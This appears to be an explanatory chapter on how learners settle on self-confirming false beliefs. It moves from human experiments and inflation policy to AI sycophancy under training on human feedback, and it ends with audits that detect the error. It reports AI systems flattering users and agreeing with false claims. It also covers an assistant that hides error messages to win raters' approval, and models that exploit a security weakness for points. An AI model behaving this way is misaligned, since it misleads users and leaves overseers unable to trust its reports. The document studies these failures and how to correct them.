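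People can also select their evidence by choosing when to stop. Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026), in *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, propose that investors judge their skill by the gains and losses on what they have sold rather than by their whole portfolio. Suppose an investor holds ten shares, five of which have risen and five fallen by the same amount. If she sells four winners and one loser, 80 per cent of her sales will have made money, although she has earned nothing overall. Among clients of a Dutch bank and participants in experiments, those who more often sold for a gain were overconfident about their ability. For the bank's clients, some other trait could explain both the selling and the overconfidence.

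### Overrating oneself

The theory behind the overconfident consultant comes from Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*. Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, tested it on 171 men, mostly students in Bonn, who took an intelligence test and a week later estimated how they had ranked. They then played six rounds of a game, each with four guesses at a hidden whole number between −10 and 10. Each guess had a payoff of:

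20 + 0.8 × (28.6 × rank + number − 0.48 × |guess − number|)

Rank runs from 0 to 1. After a guess, the men saw their payoff with a little noise added. They had tables showing which combinations of rank and number would fit the payoff they saw.

Suppose the hidden number is 0 and a man overrates his rank by 10 percentiles. He starts with 0, as the researchers advised. His payoff is lower than he expected, so he concludes that the number is low and guesses −2. That lowers his payoff, so he guesses −3 and then −4. In half of the rounds, which served as a control, the screen kept showing payoffs for the first guess, so later guesses produced no new information.

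The 79 overconfident men overrated their rank by about 30 percentiles on average. Relative to the hidden number, their guesses fell by 3.7 points after the first payoff, then by a total of 4.2 and later 4.5 points as they saw more payoffs. In the control rounds, the fall was 3.4 points at first and about 3.0 afterwards. More feedback therefore made their guesses worse, but most of the decline came after the first payoff. Underconfident men overshot by 2.8 points and then corrected more than half of that, as the theory predicts.

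The overconfident men's error was about 40 per cent smaller than predicted. The theory assumes that people never revise their view of their own ability, but average overconfidence fell from 29 to 17 percentiles during the session. When Götte and Kozakiewicz allowed for these round-by-round revisions, the model explained 74 per cent of the variation in later guesses, up from 52 per cent.

Pride seems to account for some of the persistence. In another version, about 150 men played with a stranger's rank instead of their own. Compared with those who overrated themselves, those who overrated the stranger ended up 1.1 points closer to the hidden number, and more of them finished with a correct view of the rank (27 per cent, compared with 18 per cent). But the error persisted, so people can also mislearn about things that don't flatter them.

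### A confident mistake and 200 rounds of feedback

In both of these experiments, people's choices affected what they saw. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, removed that difficulty and gave people longer to learn. They told 64 students that 15 out of 100 projects succeed and that a test gives the right result for 80 per cent of projects. If a project tests positive, its chance of success is:

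(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 41 per cent

More than half of the students said 80 per cent, which ignores how rare success is. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect.

The students then saw the test result and outcome of 200 projects, one at a time, with the full record on screen. Their average answer fell only from 64 to 54 per cent. By the end, a typical student had seen about 59 positive tests, roughly 24 of them followed by success. A Bayesian who saw that record would multiply the odds of 41 per cent over 80 per cent by about 3 billion.

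Another 64 students did the same task without knowing either rate, and they reached 46 per cent. So people did worse when they started with the information needed to solve the problem.

Confidence was part of the reason. When the researchers told a further group that their first answers were wrong, without saying why, the final average was 43 per cent. People who knew the rates also lost interest in the results. When they could lock in their answers for all remaining rounds, half did so within 20 rounds, compared with 6 per cent of those who didn't know the rates. A running table that did the counting brought the final averages to 44 per cent for people who knew the rates and 41 per cent for those who didn't.

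Esponda and colleagues used these results to estimate how people learned about projects that tested positive. Those who knew the rates gave their first answer only about as much weight as four observed results, but they used only about one in ten of the results they saw. This doesn't fit Berk's theorem well, because a Bayesian who considered 41 per cent possible would have found it quickly, while one who had ruled it out would have stayed wrong even with the running table.

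The researchers found the same pattern in a voting task, with 130 people in each group. One option looked safe and the other risky, but voting for the risky-looking one could never lead to a lower payoff. After 99 more rounds, 57 per cent of people who knew the payoffs voted for the risky-looking option, compared with 75 per cent of those who had to learn from results. When the researchers made the description hard to follow, people who knew the payoffs were less sure of their first answers, and 70 per cent ended up voting for that option.

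Across the three laboratory studies, people's average answers ended up between the truth and the full mistake.

| What people estimated | Correct answer | Full mistake | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a risky project is good, from a selected sample | 25% | 56% | 48% |
| Chance of success after a positive test, among students who began at 80% | 41% | 80% | about 61% |
| Hidden number, among overconfident men (error in points) | 0 | −7.8 | −4.5 |

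On average, people kept between half and three-quarters of the error that a learner who never questioned the mistake would have made, but individuals varied widely. In the base-rate task, 13 per cent of the students who knew the rates gave the same wrong answers in round 200 as in round 1, while about a third ended with answers close to the frequencies they had seen.

### Seaweed farmers who overlooked their own data

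A laboratory session lasts an hour or two, but the Indonesian farmers studied in *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) had grown seaweed for an average of 18 years. They grow it by tying pieces, called pods, to lines in shallow water. Nearly all of the 489 farmers surveyed could say how far apart they set their lines, but 86 per cent couldn't say how big their pods were.

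The researchers ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers, with about 300 pods each. For one group of farmers, they sorted the pods that the farmer had cut as usual into small, medium and large. For the other group, they tested a wider range of weights. The typical farmer in the first group would have earned an estimated 7 per cent more by switching from his average size to the best of the sizes he already used. In the second group, switching to the best size tested would have raised the typical farmer's income by an estimated 38 per cent. Farmers had done much better with the spacing between pods, which they did keep track of. The usual 15 centimetres worked better than 20 for 80 per cent of the farmers tested.

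Unlike the bookkeeper, who has no data about her assistant because she never delegates, the farmers had plenty of data. They cut pods of different sizes every season but didn't notice which size had produced which harvest. In Hanna and colleagues' model, attention takes effort, and a farmer who doubts that size matters won't notice the evidence that it does. The resulting loss can be very large even when noticing would take little effort. An analyst who describes a feedback loop should therefore list the information each party takes in, which may be much less than what is available to it.

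Watching the trial did not measurably change the size of the farmers' pods. The researchers later gave each farmer a table showing which size had earned most on his plot, and explained it to him. About two months after that, pods had shrunk since the start of the study in both the trial and control groups, but by about 7 grams less in the trial group. This effect is only weakly significant, and not even that (p = 0.14) when the analysis controls for fixed differences between farmers. There is stronger evidence that the effect changed between the end of the trial and the follow-up after the table (p = 0.015 with the same controls).

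The farmers may simply have followed expert advice, although only about 10 per cent had said beforehand that they would change their methods because an official or a charity recommended it. About 40 per cent had said they would respond to results from other plots. The researchers didn't measure later incomes, so the gains are projections from the trials.

### American inflation

The economist Thomas Sargent applied the idea of a self-confirming false belief to a whole country in *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999). The government in his book, like the one in Esponda and Pouzo's example, doesn't realise that only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment.

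Suppose unemployment equals 5 per cent minus any unexpected inflation. The government sets an inflation target, which it hits apart from small random errors, and the public knows the target. The government wants to keep unemployment² + inflation² as low as possible. If its target has been zero, the random errors trace out a line:

unemployment = 5 − inflation

According to this line, inflation of 2.5 per cent would reduce unemployment to 2.5 per cent, which is the best combination available. The government raises its target, the public comes to expect the higher inflation, and unemployment stays at 5 per cent.

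This is an example of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a relationship estimated under one policy can break down under another because people change their expectations. Fudenberg and Levine trace both it and self-confirming equilibrium to false beliefs about what would happen off-path. In the Lucas case, the false belief leads to a new policy whose results contradict the belief, whereas in a self-confirming equilibrium it leads to the policy already in place, so contrary data may never arise.

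A mistaken belief can still become stable after evidence has exposed an error. If the government keeps its theory but discards its old data, random deviations of inflation from the new target produce data that fit the line unemployment = 7.5 − inflation, and the government raises the target to 3.75. The target keeps rising towards 5, where the line becomes unemployment = 10 − inflation. The government now expects unemployment of 5 per cent and gets it. It thinks that ending inflation would double unemployment, but unemployment would stay the same once the public expected inflation to end.

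Sargent's government can escape because it keeps re-estimating the line and gives recent data more weight. An unusual run of shocks may make the trade-off look weaker and lead the government to lower its inflation target slightly. Inflation then falls while unemployment barely changes, so the trade-off looks weaker still. If targets of 5 and 3 were equally common in the data, and the random errors had a standard deviation of 1, the estimated line would be half as steep and the government would aim for 2.8. Inflation can fall quickly in this way, though in Sargent's model it later drifts back up.

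Sargent, Noah Williams and Tao Zha estimated a related model from post-war American data in *Shocks and Government Beliefs* (2006). By their estimates, shocks in the 1970s made policymakers misjudge the trade-off, which caused inflation to rise sharply. Policymakers kept updating their beliefs, and by the early 1980s those beliefs had changed enough to explain why the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker brought inflation down.

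In these estimates, policymakers' harmful mistake lasted for years but was not permanent. Their beliefs are also inferred from the same inflation that those beliefs are supposed to explain. Oil prices, political pressure and overestimates of the economy's spare capacity may explain some of that inflation.

### Objections to the evidence

One or two hundred rounds is a short test of a theory about the long run, and people may tolerate a small loss in a laboratory that they would investigate at work. However, most of the improvement in the base-rate task came in the first 100 rounds, so more of the same feedback might not have helped much. The seaweed farmers had many years to learn, and their own income was at stake.

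People who sign up for experiments may also differ from those who don't. List (2026) shows that letting people choose whether to enter an experiment biases its results in the same way as letting them choose their own treatment. Suppose a message shifts the beliefs of half the population by 10 points and has no effect on the rest. If the people it affects are three times as likely to sign up, the average shift in the experiment will be 7.5 points instead of 5. The seaweed study is less prone to this bias, because the researchers drew farmers at random from a census and everyone they invited to the trials took part.

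Inattention is a more serious alternative to the theory. The running table and the seaweed summaries gave people data they could already have used, and a learner with a fixed false model would have ignored them. But inattention can't explain the mistake in the selected-sample task, where a running table would have confirmed it by showing that the risky project succeeded 56 per cent of the time.

A researcher who is free to choose any false assumption can explain almost any failure to learn. Hanna and colleagues make this objection to models that assume people fail to optimise certain things. They avoided the problem by asking farmers what they knew about pod size before the trials. Götte and Kozakiewicz also measured overconfidence before the guessing game. The account of American inflation is weaker on this point because nobody measured policymakers' beliefs separately before fitting the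 model.

### What may apply to people learning about AI systems

Of these errors, selection neglect is the most likely to carry over, because it requires only a biased sample and a user who doesn't ask how it was selected. For example, a company might set up an assistant to show an answer only when a second system agrees with it. Staff who judged the assistant by the answers they saw would overrate it, and might then trust it in a setting without the filter.

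The base-rate results suggest that a published accuracy figure could discourage users from keeping track of their own results. If a bookkeeper reads that her assistant gets 80 per cent of tasks right, she may apply that figure to every kind of task and pay little attention to which ones fail. Like the seaweed farmers, she might also vary how much background she includes in her requests without noticing that it affects the answers. If she overrates her instructions, she might blame the assistant for results that are partly her fault.

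These errors probably won't be the same size with AI assistants, because their size depended on the stakes, the feedback and how easily people could see what mattered. The laboratory tasks also stayed the same from round to round, whereas an assistant may change with each update or adapt to its user. In most of the human–AI experiments described earlier, only one side could learn at a time.

A direct test would need a known truth and two learners. Researchers could build an assistant that always gets 80 per cent of hard tasks right and follows a simple, published rule for learning when to offer help. Before starting, participants would rate the assistant's ability and their own, and say which success rates they considered possible. The researchers would use these answers to predict where each pair would settle, and publish the predictions in advance. Participants would then work through several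 hundred tasks, and the researchers would pay them for accurate beliefs, including beliefs about tasks they never delegated.

Control participants would work with an assistant that replayed the offers it had made to someone else, so their choices couldn't influence it. If their beliefs ended up just as wrong, the loop would not be the cause. Towards the end, the researchers would make some participants delegate and give others a summary of results they had already seen. If delegating corrected the mistake, the participants had lacked evidence. If the summary corrected it, they had overlooked evidence. If neither corrected it, they had probably ruled out the truth from the start.

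## Applying the analysis to training on human feedback

Xu and colleagues show how an AI system trained on human feedback could settle on flattery even if people approve of honest answers more often than flattering ones. In their model, users repeatedly state false beliefs. The system either agrees with the user or corrects them, then learns whether they approved.

Suppose users approve of 60 per cent of agreeing answers and 80 per cent of honest ones. The system doesn't know these rates. It assumes that agreeing answers win approval with probability θ and honest ones with probability 1 − θ, so it has only θ to learn, and the more it thinks users like agreement, the less it thinks they like honesty. No value of θ gives both 0.6 and 0.8, so the model is misspecified.

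### The best-fitting belief

To this system, approval of an agreeing answer and disapproval of an honest one are the same evidence, because it gives both of them probability θ. It is therefore estimating the bias of a single coin, and the best-fitting θ is the share of its answers that end in either of those two ways. If it agrees in a share a of its answers, and the true approval rates are p_A for agreeing and p_H for honesty, then:

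θ = a × p_A + (1 − a) × (1 − p_H)

Minimising the KL divergence gives the same formula. With rates of 0.6 and 0.8, it becomes θ = 0.2 + 0.4a. Agreeing looks better when θ is above 0.5, or when the system agrees more than 75 per cent of the time.

A system that always agrees comes to believe that θ is 0.6. It correctly estimates what agreeing earns, but it expects honesty to earn 0.4 when honesty would earn 0.8. A system that is always honest comes to believe that θ is 0.2. It correctly estimates what honesty earns and underestimates what agreeing would earn, which does no harm here. Both outcomes are Berk–Nash equilibria, so the system's early behaviour can determine which one it reaches.

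Other approval rates lead to different behaviour.

| Approval of agreeing | Approval of honesty | θ after only agreeing | θ after only honesty | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Honest |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Agrees |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Either, depending on the start |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Keeps switching |

In the last row, a system that agrees wins approval only a fifth of the time and concludes that honesty would earn 0.8. It tries honesty, earns 0.4 and concludes that agreeing would earn 0.6. If it kept its whole record, it would end up agreeing in about a quarter of its answers. It would then expect to earn 0.5 from either kind of answer, but would earn 0.35 on average.

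A learner given both approval rates would be honest whenever users approved of honest answers more often than agreeing ones. The system in the model is certain to become honest only if users approve of more than half of its honest answers and fewer than half of its agreeing ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that, besides rewarding honesty more than agreement, developers must make agreement fail more often than it succeeds.

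That conclusion depends on the form of the mistake. If the system assumed that the two rates added to 1.4, agreeing all the time would lead it to expect 0.8 from honesty, and it would switch to honesty. Xu and colleagues chose their version as a simple example to represent many possible mistakes. They also use the same equations to model hallucination in a system that can't distinguish fluency from accuracy.

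### Why a few honest trials don't help

While the system always agrees, a θ of 0.6 predicts its data perfectly, and its belief about honesty is simply untested. Exploration looks like the obvious cure. Suppose its developers make it give an honest answer one time in five. After 1,000 answers, its typical record looks like this:

| | Answers | Approvals | True approval rate | Rate the system expects |
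|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | 800 | 480 | 60% | 52% |
| Honest | 200 | 160 | 80% | 48% |

The 480 approvals of agreeing answers and the 40 disapprovals of honest ones give an estimate of 0.52 for θ. The system still agrees whenever it is free to choose, and a million more answers in the same proportions would only increase its confidence in that estimate. Honest trials never correct the system if they make up less than 25 per cent of its answers. The record shows that honest answers do better, but the system only compares values of θ with one another.

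A system that estimates the two rates separately needs far less evidence. Suppose it also starts out expecting honesty to earn 0.4, and gives that expectation the weight of ten observed honest answers. Eleven typical trials bring its estimate above 0.6, so a system that tried honesty once in every hundred answers would reach that point after about 1,100 answers. Any sustained rate of exploration would eventually correct the mistake. Without exploration, this system can stay wrong as long as the other one, so a record of constant agreement doesn't show which kind of learner produced it.

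The 25 per cent threshold applies to the part of the record the system still uses. If it used only its last ten answers, three honest ones would typically be enough to change its behaviour.

### Experiments on six model families

Xu and colleagues tested the predictions on Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In each round, a simulated user stated a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct it. The model then randomly scored 1 or 0, with one probability of scoring 1 for agreeing and another for correcting. The researchers tested a 10 × 10 grid of these two probabilities, with ten runs of 50 rounds at each point. They prompted the model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and showed it its last ten choices and their scores.

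All four kinds of behaviour appeared. In the final rounds, the models hardly ever agreed when only honesty scored well, and nearly always agreed when only agreement did. Results varied widely from run to run when both scored well, and the models switched most often when both scored badly.

This is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because a learner with a correct model could behave the same way. Suppose the learner estimates the two rates separately, and guesses a half for any option missing from its last ten choices. If both true rates are above a half, the option it is using will usually look better than the other, so it will tend to stay. If both are below a half, the other option will keep looking better, so the learner will keep switching. Xu and colleagues compare their results with a learner that already knows both rates, but the models had to learn them.

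A sharper test would show the models a longer record and force them to be honest in one round out of five. At approval rates of 0.6 and 0.8, a learner with a single θ would keep agreeing in the other rounds, while a learner with separate estimates would switch to honesty.

The ten-round memory also makes the results depend heavily on luck. A learner with a single θ would try honesty if four or fewer of ten agreeing answers won approval. With an approval rate of 0.6, the chance of this is 17 per cent. For ten honest answers with an approval rate of 0.8, the chance of four or fewer approvals is only 0.6 per cent. Over 50 rounds, even a system that fitted the theory exactly would often switch from agreement to honesty.

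A second experiment concerned deception. The model could report a security weakness and gain 10 points, or exploit it and gain 100 points if undetected but lose 100 if caught. Exploiting had the higher expected score only if the chance of getting caught was below 45 per cent. The researchers varied the true chance from 0 to 100 per cent and used the prompt to set the model's beliefs about it.

| What the prompt told the model | What the model did |
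|---|---|
| The risk is below 10%, and failures should rarely change this estimate | Exploited the weakness nearly every time, even when it was always caught |
| Use the observed frequency, but keep the estimate between 10% and 60% | Exploited less as the risk rose, but often didn't stop when the risk passed 45% |
| The risk is above 90%, and safety comes first | Almost never exploited the weakness, even when there was no risk |

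The first and last rows mainly show that models follow instructions about what to believe. They illustrate what a fixed belief can do, but they can't show that training gives models such beliefs. The middle row is more informative because the model had some freedom to learn. A learner that had seen a risk above 45 per cent and remembered it should have stopped. The short memory may explain why many didn't, because after ten reports in a row the prompt no longer contained any record of the results of exploiting.

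### Whether training contains this mistake

In both experiments, the models learned only from their prompts, and their weights stayed fixed. The results therefore show how a finished model responds to scores in its prompt, but not what happens when developers use scores to change the model.

Common training methods need not contain the assumed mistake. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

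Suppose agreeing has a reward of 0.6, honesty has a reward of 0.8, and β is 5. The odds of honesty against agreement then rise by a factor of e^(5 × 0.2), or 2.72, so a system that was honest in 20 per cent of its answers becomes honest in 40 per cent. Under the single-θ model, the same system would have kept agreeing. The outcomes differ because this kind of training never infers the reward for honesty from the reward for agreement.

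A system can still get stuck if its answers hardly vary. If it was honest 1 per cent of the time, training would raise that only to 2.7 per cent, and if it was never honest, there would be no honest answers to reinforce. In practice, developers train on a limited sample of answers, so very rare ones may not appear. But this problem comes from a lack of evidence, so sustained exploration would correct it.

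The mistake could more easily arise in the reward model, which has to predict approval for answers that nobody has rated. Suppose 80 per cent of the comparisons used to train it concern matters of taste, and people prefer the agreeing answer in 70 per cent of those. The rest concern facts, and people prefer the honest answer to the agreeing one in 80 per cent of those. If the reward model gives agreement the same bonus everywhere, it fits the data best by predicting that the agreeing answer wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60 per cent of the time, even on factual questions, where it actually wins 20 per cent of the time.

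This bonus would stay positive until factual questions made up more than 40 per cent of the comparisons. Given enough data, a reward model with separate bonuses for taste and facts would get both right with any mixture. Poor generalisation by a reward model can therefore have the same effect as the single θ. The system trained on its scores would become sycophantic even though raters wanted corrections.

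Large reward models can represent the difference between taste and fact, but they may not learn it. Shapira and colleagues gave public reward models factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30 to 40 per cent of questions, the replies endorsing the mistake had the higher average score. We can't tell from the scores alone whether raters would have preferred agreement on those questions or the reward models had generalised badly. Corrections scored higher on most questions, so other factors usually outweigh any general bonus these models give for agreement.

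### When raters prefer agreement

Shapira and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, in which raters reward agreement and the system correctly learns that they do. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of human judgements, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues add that this held after the analysis controlled for truthfulness. Raters may find agreement kinder, or they may share the user's mistake.

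In their theory, such a bias carries over to a reward model that can fit the raters' choices exactly if the average log-odds of an agreeing answer beating a correction are above zero. The reward model then favours agreement on average. This condition is not the same as agreement winning most comparisons. Suppose agreement wins 55 per cent of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 5 per cent of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 = −0.11, so the reward model favours correction on average.

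Stronger training can increase sycophancy where weaker training would reduce it. Suppose every correction scores 0.3, while agreeing answers usually score 0 but one in twenty scores 3. Agreeing answers have the lower average score, 0.15, and weak training (β = 0.1) makes them slightly rarer. With β = 1, the few high-scoring answers raise the average multiplier e^(βr) for agreeing answers to 1.95, compared with 1.35 for corrections, so the system becomes more sycophantic.

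To test the basic prediction, Shapira and colleagues had a system produce several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As they increased the number of answers, agreement rose on questions where the reward model gave it higher scores on average and fell on the others. The system was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it. These results support the step from reward to behaviour. They provide less evidence about how raters' preferences shaped the reward models, which the researchers had not trained themselves.

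*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) takes the opposing side, as its title suggests. It measures sycophancy at different points in training, for example by counting how often a model gives up a correct answer as rebuttals become more forceful. This is a good approach to the dispute, because if sycophancy increases between two stages, something the developers did in between probably caused it.

The AI system's own behaviour can also distort the feedback. Comparisons directly show whether raters prefer agreement or correction only when they pair an agreeing answer with a correction. If developers draw both answers at random from the current system, half of the comparisons are such pairs when the system agrees half of the time. The share falls to 18 per cent when it agrees 90 per cent of the time, and to about 2 per cent when it agrees 99 per cent of the time. A system that becomes more sycophantic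 therefore produces less of the evidence that could correct it.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions, because a user who holds a mistaken belief will tend to favour answers that agree with it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, ratings from users would encourage sycophancy more than ratings from people who had no part in the conversation.

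### Raters who see only part of the work

People can also reward the wrong behaviour because they misjudge what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software for a user who sees only a log. The assistant can hide error messages, so if the log is empty, the user can't tell whether the installation failed or the assistant never attempted it.

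Suppose an installation works half of the time and is worth 6 when it does. A failure is worth −5 if the log shows the error and −6 if it doesn't, because a hidden fault takes longer to find. Skipping the installation is worth 0. When the user sees an empty log, she assigns probability h to a hidden failure and 1 − h to the assistant having skipped the installation.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as the user sees it |
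|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 3 − 3h |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −6h |

Hiding errors looks better to her than showing them unless h is above 0.83. If she thinks the two explanations for an empty log are equally likely, hiding errors seems worth 1.5 to her, and training on her ratings teaches the assistant to hide them. Once it always hides errors, every empty log means a failure. If she worked this out, she would raise h to 1 and start to prefer visible errors. Lang and colleagues note that the distortion disappears when a rater knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly, but they consider this unrealistic. A user who sees only the logs may never learn what the empty ones mean.

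If an overly suspicious rater assumes that an empty log means the assistant did nothing, the assistant may learn to produce long logs that she would rather not read, to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call hiding errors deceptive inflation. Their main theorem covers cases where what happened fully determines what the rater sees. In those cases, if training on her ratings leads to behaviour worse than the best available, that behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

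The researchers also tried taking the rater's limited view into account. In four simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that used the rater's known beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of the three to luck, because the ratings didn't contain enough information to identify the best behaviour. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors, so no rating of it can show how much the user would mind that readiness.

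*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea using beliefs about a few features of the behaviour. One of its examples is an old experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand had succeeded when it was only in front of the ball. If developers knew that an evaluator believed this, they could attribute her approval to grasping the ball and wouldn't reward the robot for hovering near it.

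This works only if her beliefs vary enough between videos. Suppose she gives 5 points to a video in which she thinks the hand reached the ball and grasped it. From that score, the developers learn only the combined value of reaching and grasping. If she gives 1 point to another video in which she thinks the hand only reached the ball, they can work out that grasping is worth 4 points. They still need to know what she believed about each video. Lang and Forré suggest adapting existing AI models to represent such beliefs approximately, but their work is theoretical.

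### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update included a new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI thought that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the users' ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Users were rating replies to their own messages, and Shapira and colleagues would expect the bias towards agreement to be strongest in such ratings.

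Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the few users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users' positive reactions. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began a full rollback on Monday.

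The developers seem to have held the false belief here. They took users' approval as evidence that the update was an improvement. The trial with users measured approval through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and usage. It was a poor independent check on the new training signal because it was likely to favour the same agreeable behaviour that the signal rewarded. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model underestimated how much users would like honest answers, as the system in Xu and colleagues' theory does.

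The mistake wasn't stable either, because the developers also looked at other evidence after the release and reversed their decision within three days. An error of this kind could have lasted longer at a company that watched only its approval figures. We can't tell from this episode how much each change contributed, since OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that isolates their effects.

### Sycophancy in current models

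Sycophancy remains common in 2026. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 further models from 17 companies with the questions from their decision experiment. Every model gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it, and newer models were not clearly better or worse than older ones. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored 8,830 responses from three generations of Google's Gemini models on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview averaged 1.42, but the generation between them did markedly worse.

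Some developers report progress. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though slightly more prone to discouraging or moralising replies.

*FIGS* (2026) measures both problems in longer conversations. It tests eight models on 390 scenarios that invite sycophancy and 110 in which some validation is appropriate and a model can fail by being cold. The researchers ran each model with an ordinary system prompt and with one instructing it to put accuracy first.

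| Model | Sycophantic failures, ordinary prompt | Sycophantic failures, accuracy prompt | Failures where validation was appropriate, ordinary prompt | Failures where validation was appropriate, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |

Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate of sycophantic failures under the ordinary prompt, at 26.2 per cent, and five of the eight models failed in roughly half of the scenarios or more. The accuracy prompt, a short instruction, reduced sycophancy in all eight, so current models probably can distinguish agreement from accuracy. But with that prompt, all eight also failed more often when validation was appropriate. Agreement and warmth therefore seem to be partly linked in these models, which gives some support to the idea of a single scale.

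These studies define sycophancy differently, so their percentages and scores aren't comparable. They also measure only what models do, and the same lasting tendency to agree could come from a system that underestimates how much users approve of honesty or from one that has correctly learned what its raters reward.

### Whose belief is false

The same flattering answer can therefore result from several combinations of true and false beliefs.

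| Situation | What the system expects people to approve of | What people believe |
|---|---|---|
| Users would welcome corrections, but the system expects them to object | False | May be correct |
| Raters know that an answer is false but reward it because it is kind | Correct | Correct |
| Raters reward a false answer because they think it is true | Correct | False |
| Raters reward a hidden failure because they think nothing went wrong | Correct | False |
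| The system expects users to object to corrections, and they take its agreement as confirmation | False | False |

The best evidence about real training concerns rows in which the system's expectations are correct but the reward is flawed. This evidence includes raters' preference for responses that match their views and OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues' theory describes the first row. It doesn't include a user who learns, so it would have to be extended to cover the last row.

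Suppose the bookkeeper makes a mistake in 30 per cent of the accounts she asks her assistant to check. She believes it would point out nine mistakes in ten, but it never points out any, because it expects her to disapprove. Each time it agrees with her figures, she lowers her estimate of the chance that they contain a mistake from 30 per cent to (0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7), or about 4 per cent, although the true chance is still 30 per cent.

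She approves of these answers because she thinks they are accurate, and her approval strengthens the assistant's belief that agreement is what she wants. If she would approve of corrections even more often, both are wrong, and neither sees evidence of it. Asking her to rate more answers of the same kind wouldn't help. She would have to discover a mistake the assistant had let through, or the assistant would have to start correcting her.

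## Detecting and correcting a settled false belief

If the bookkeeper's assistant never corrects her, an analyst can't use its approval ratings to find the mistakes it lets through. The analyst needs other evidence, or another way to interpret the existing evidence. Checks that use existing records take the least work, so they come first.

### Comparing forecasts with results

An analyst can begin by comparing a learner's predictions with what happens. If the gap is large after plenty of data, as it was for the learner who thought a fair coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the learner's model usually leaves out the truth or the learner isn't using all the data.

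The comparison should cover each action separately. Nyarko's monopolist predicted its total revenue correctly while misjudging its sales at both prices.

A learner's forecasts can match results even when its model is wrong, because the error may concern actions it never takes. The sycophantic system, for example, correctly predicts the approval it gets for always agreeing, but it is mistaken about honest answers, which it never gives. If forecasts match results, the analyst should therefore list the actions the learner avoids, find the beliefs that make it avoid them, and test those beliefs.

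### A randomised audit

In the sycophancy example, users approve of 60 per cent of agreeing answers and 80 per cent of honest ones, but the system predicts approval for only 40 per cent of honest ones. To test this prediction, its developers could randomly choose 20 conversations in which a user states a false belief, have the system correct the user, and count the approvals of those 20 answers separately. The choice should be random because a system that chose when to be honest might choose the users who least mind being corrected.

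| Result of the audit | Chance if the true rate is 40% | Chance if it is 60% | Chance if it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or more approvals out of 20 | 2.1% | 41.6% | 96.8% |
| 16 or more approvals out of 20 | 0.03% | 5.1% | 63.0% |
| 37 or more approvals out of 50 | below 0.01% | 2.8% | 88.9% |

Thirteen approvals would be good evidence against the system's belief. But they wouldn't show that honesty wins approval more often than agreement, because a true approval rate of 60 per cent would produce 13 or more approvals about four times in ten. The developers would need about 50 honest answers to settle that question.

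Adding the same 20 honest answers to the system's ordinary record has almost no effect, because the system assumes that the approval rates for agreeing and honest answers add up to one. Suppose the record also contains 980 agreeing answers, of which users approved 588, and users approve of 16 of the 20 honest ones. The system's estimate of the approval rate for agreement falls only from 0.6 to 0.592, and the system keeps agreeing.

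A separate count works because it leaves out the 980 agreeing answers, which are evidence about honesty only if one already accepts the assumption in doubt. Comparing models on the full record also provides evidence of the error, because the record is about 700 times as probable under the true pair of rates as under the system's best estimate.

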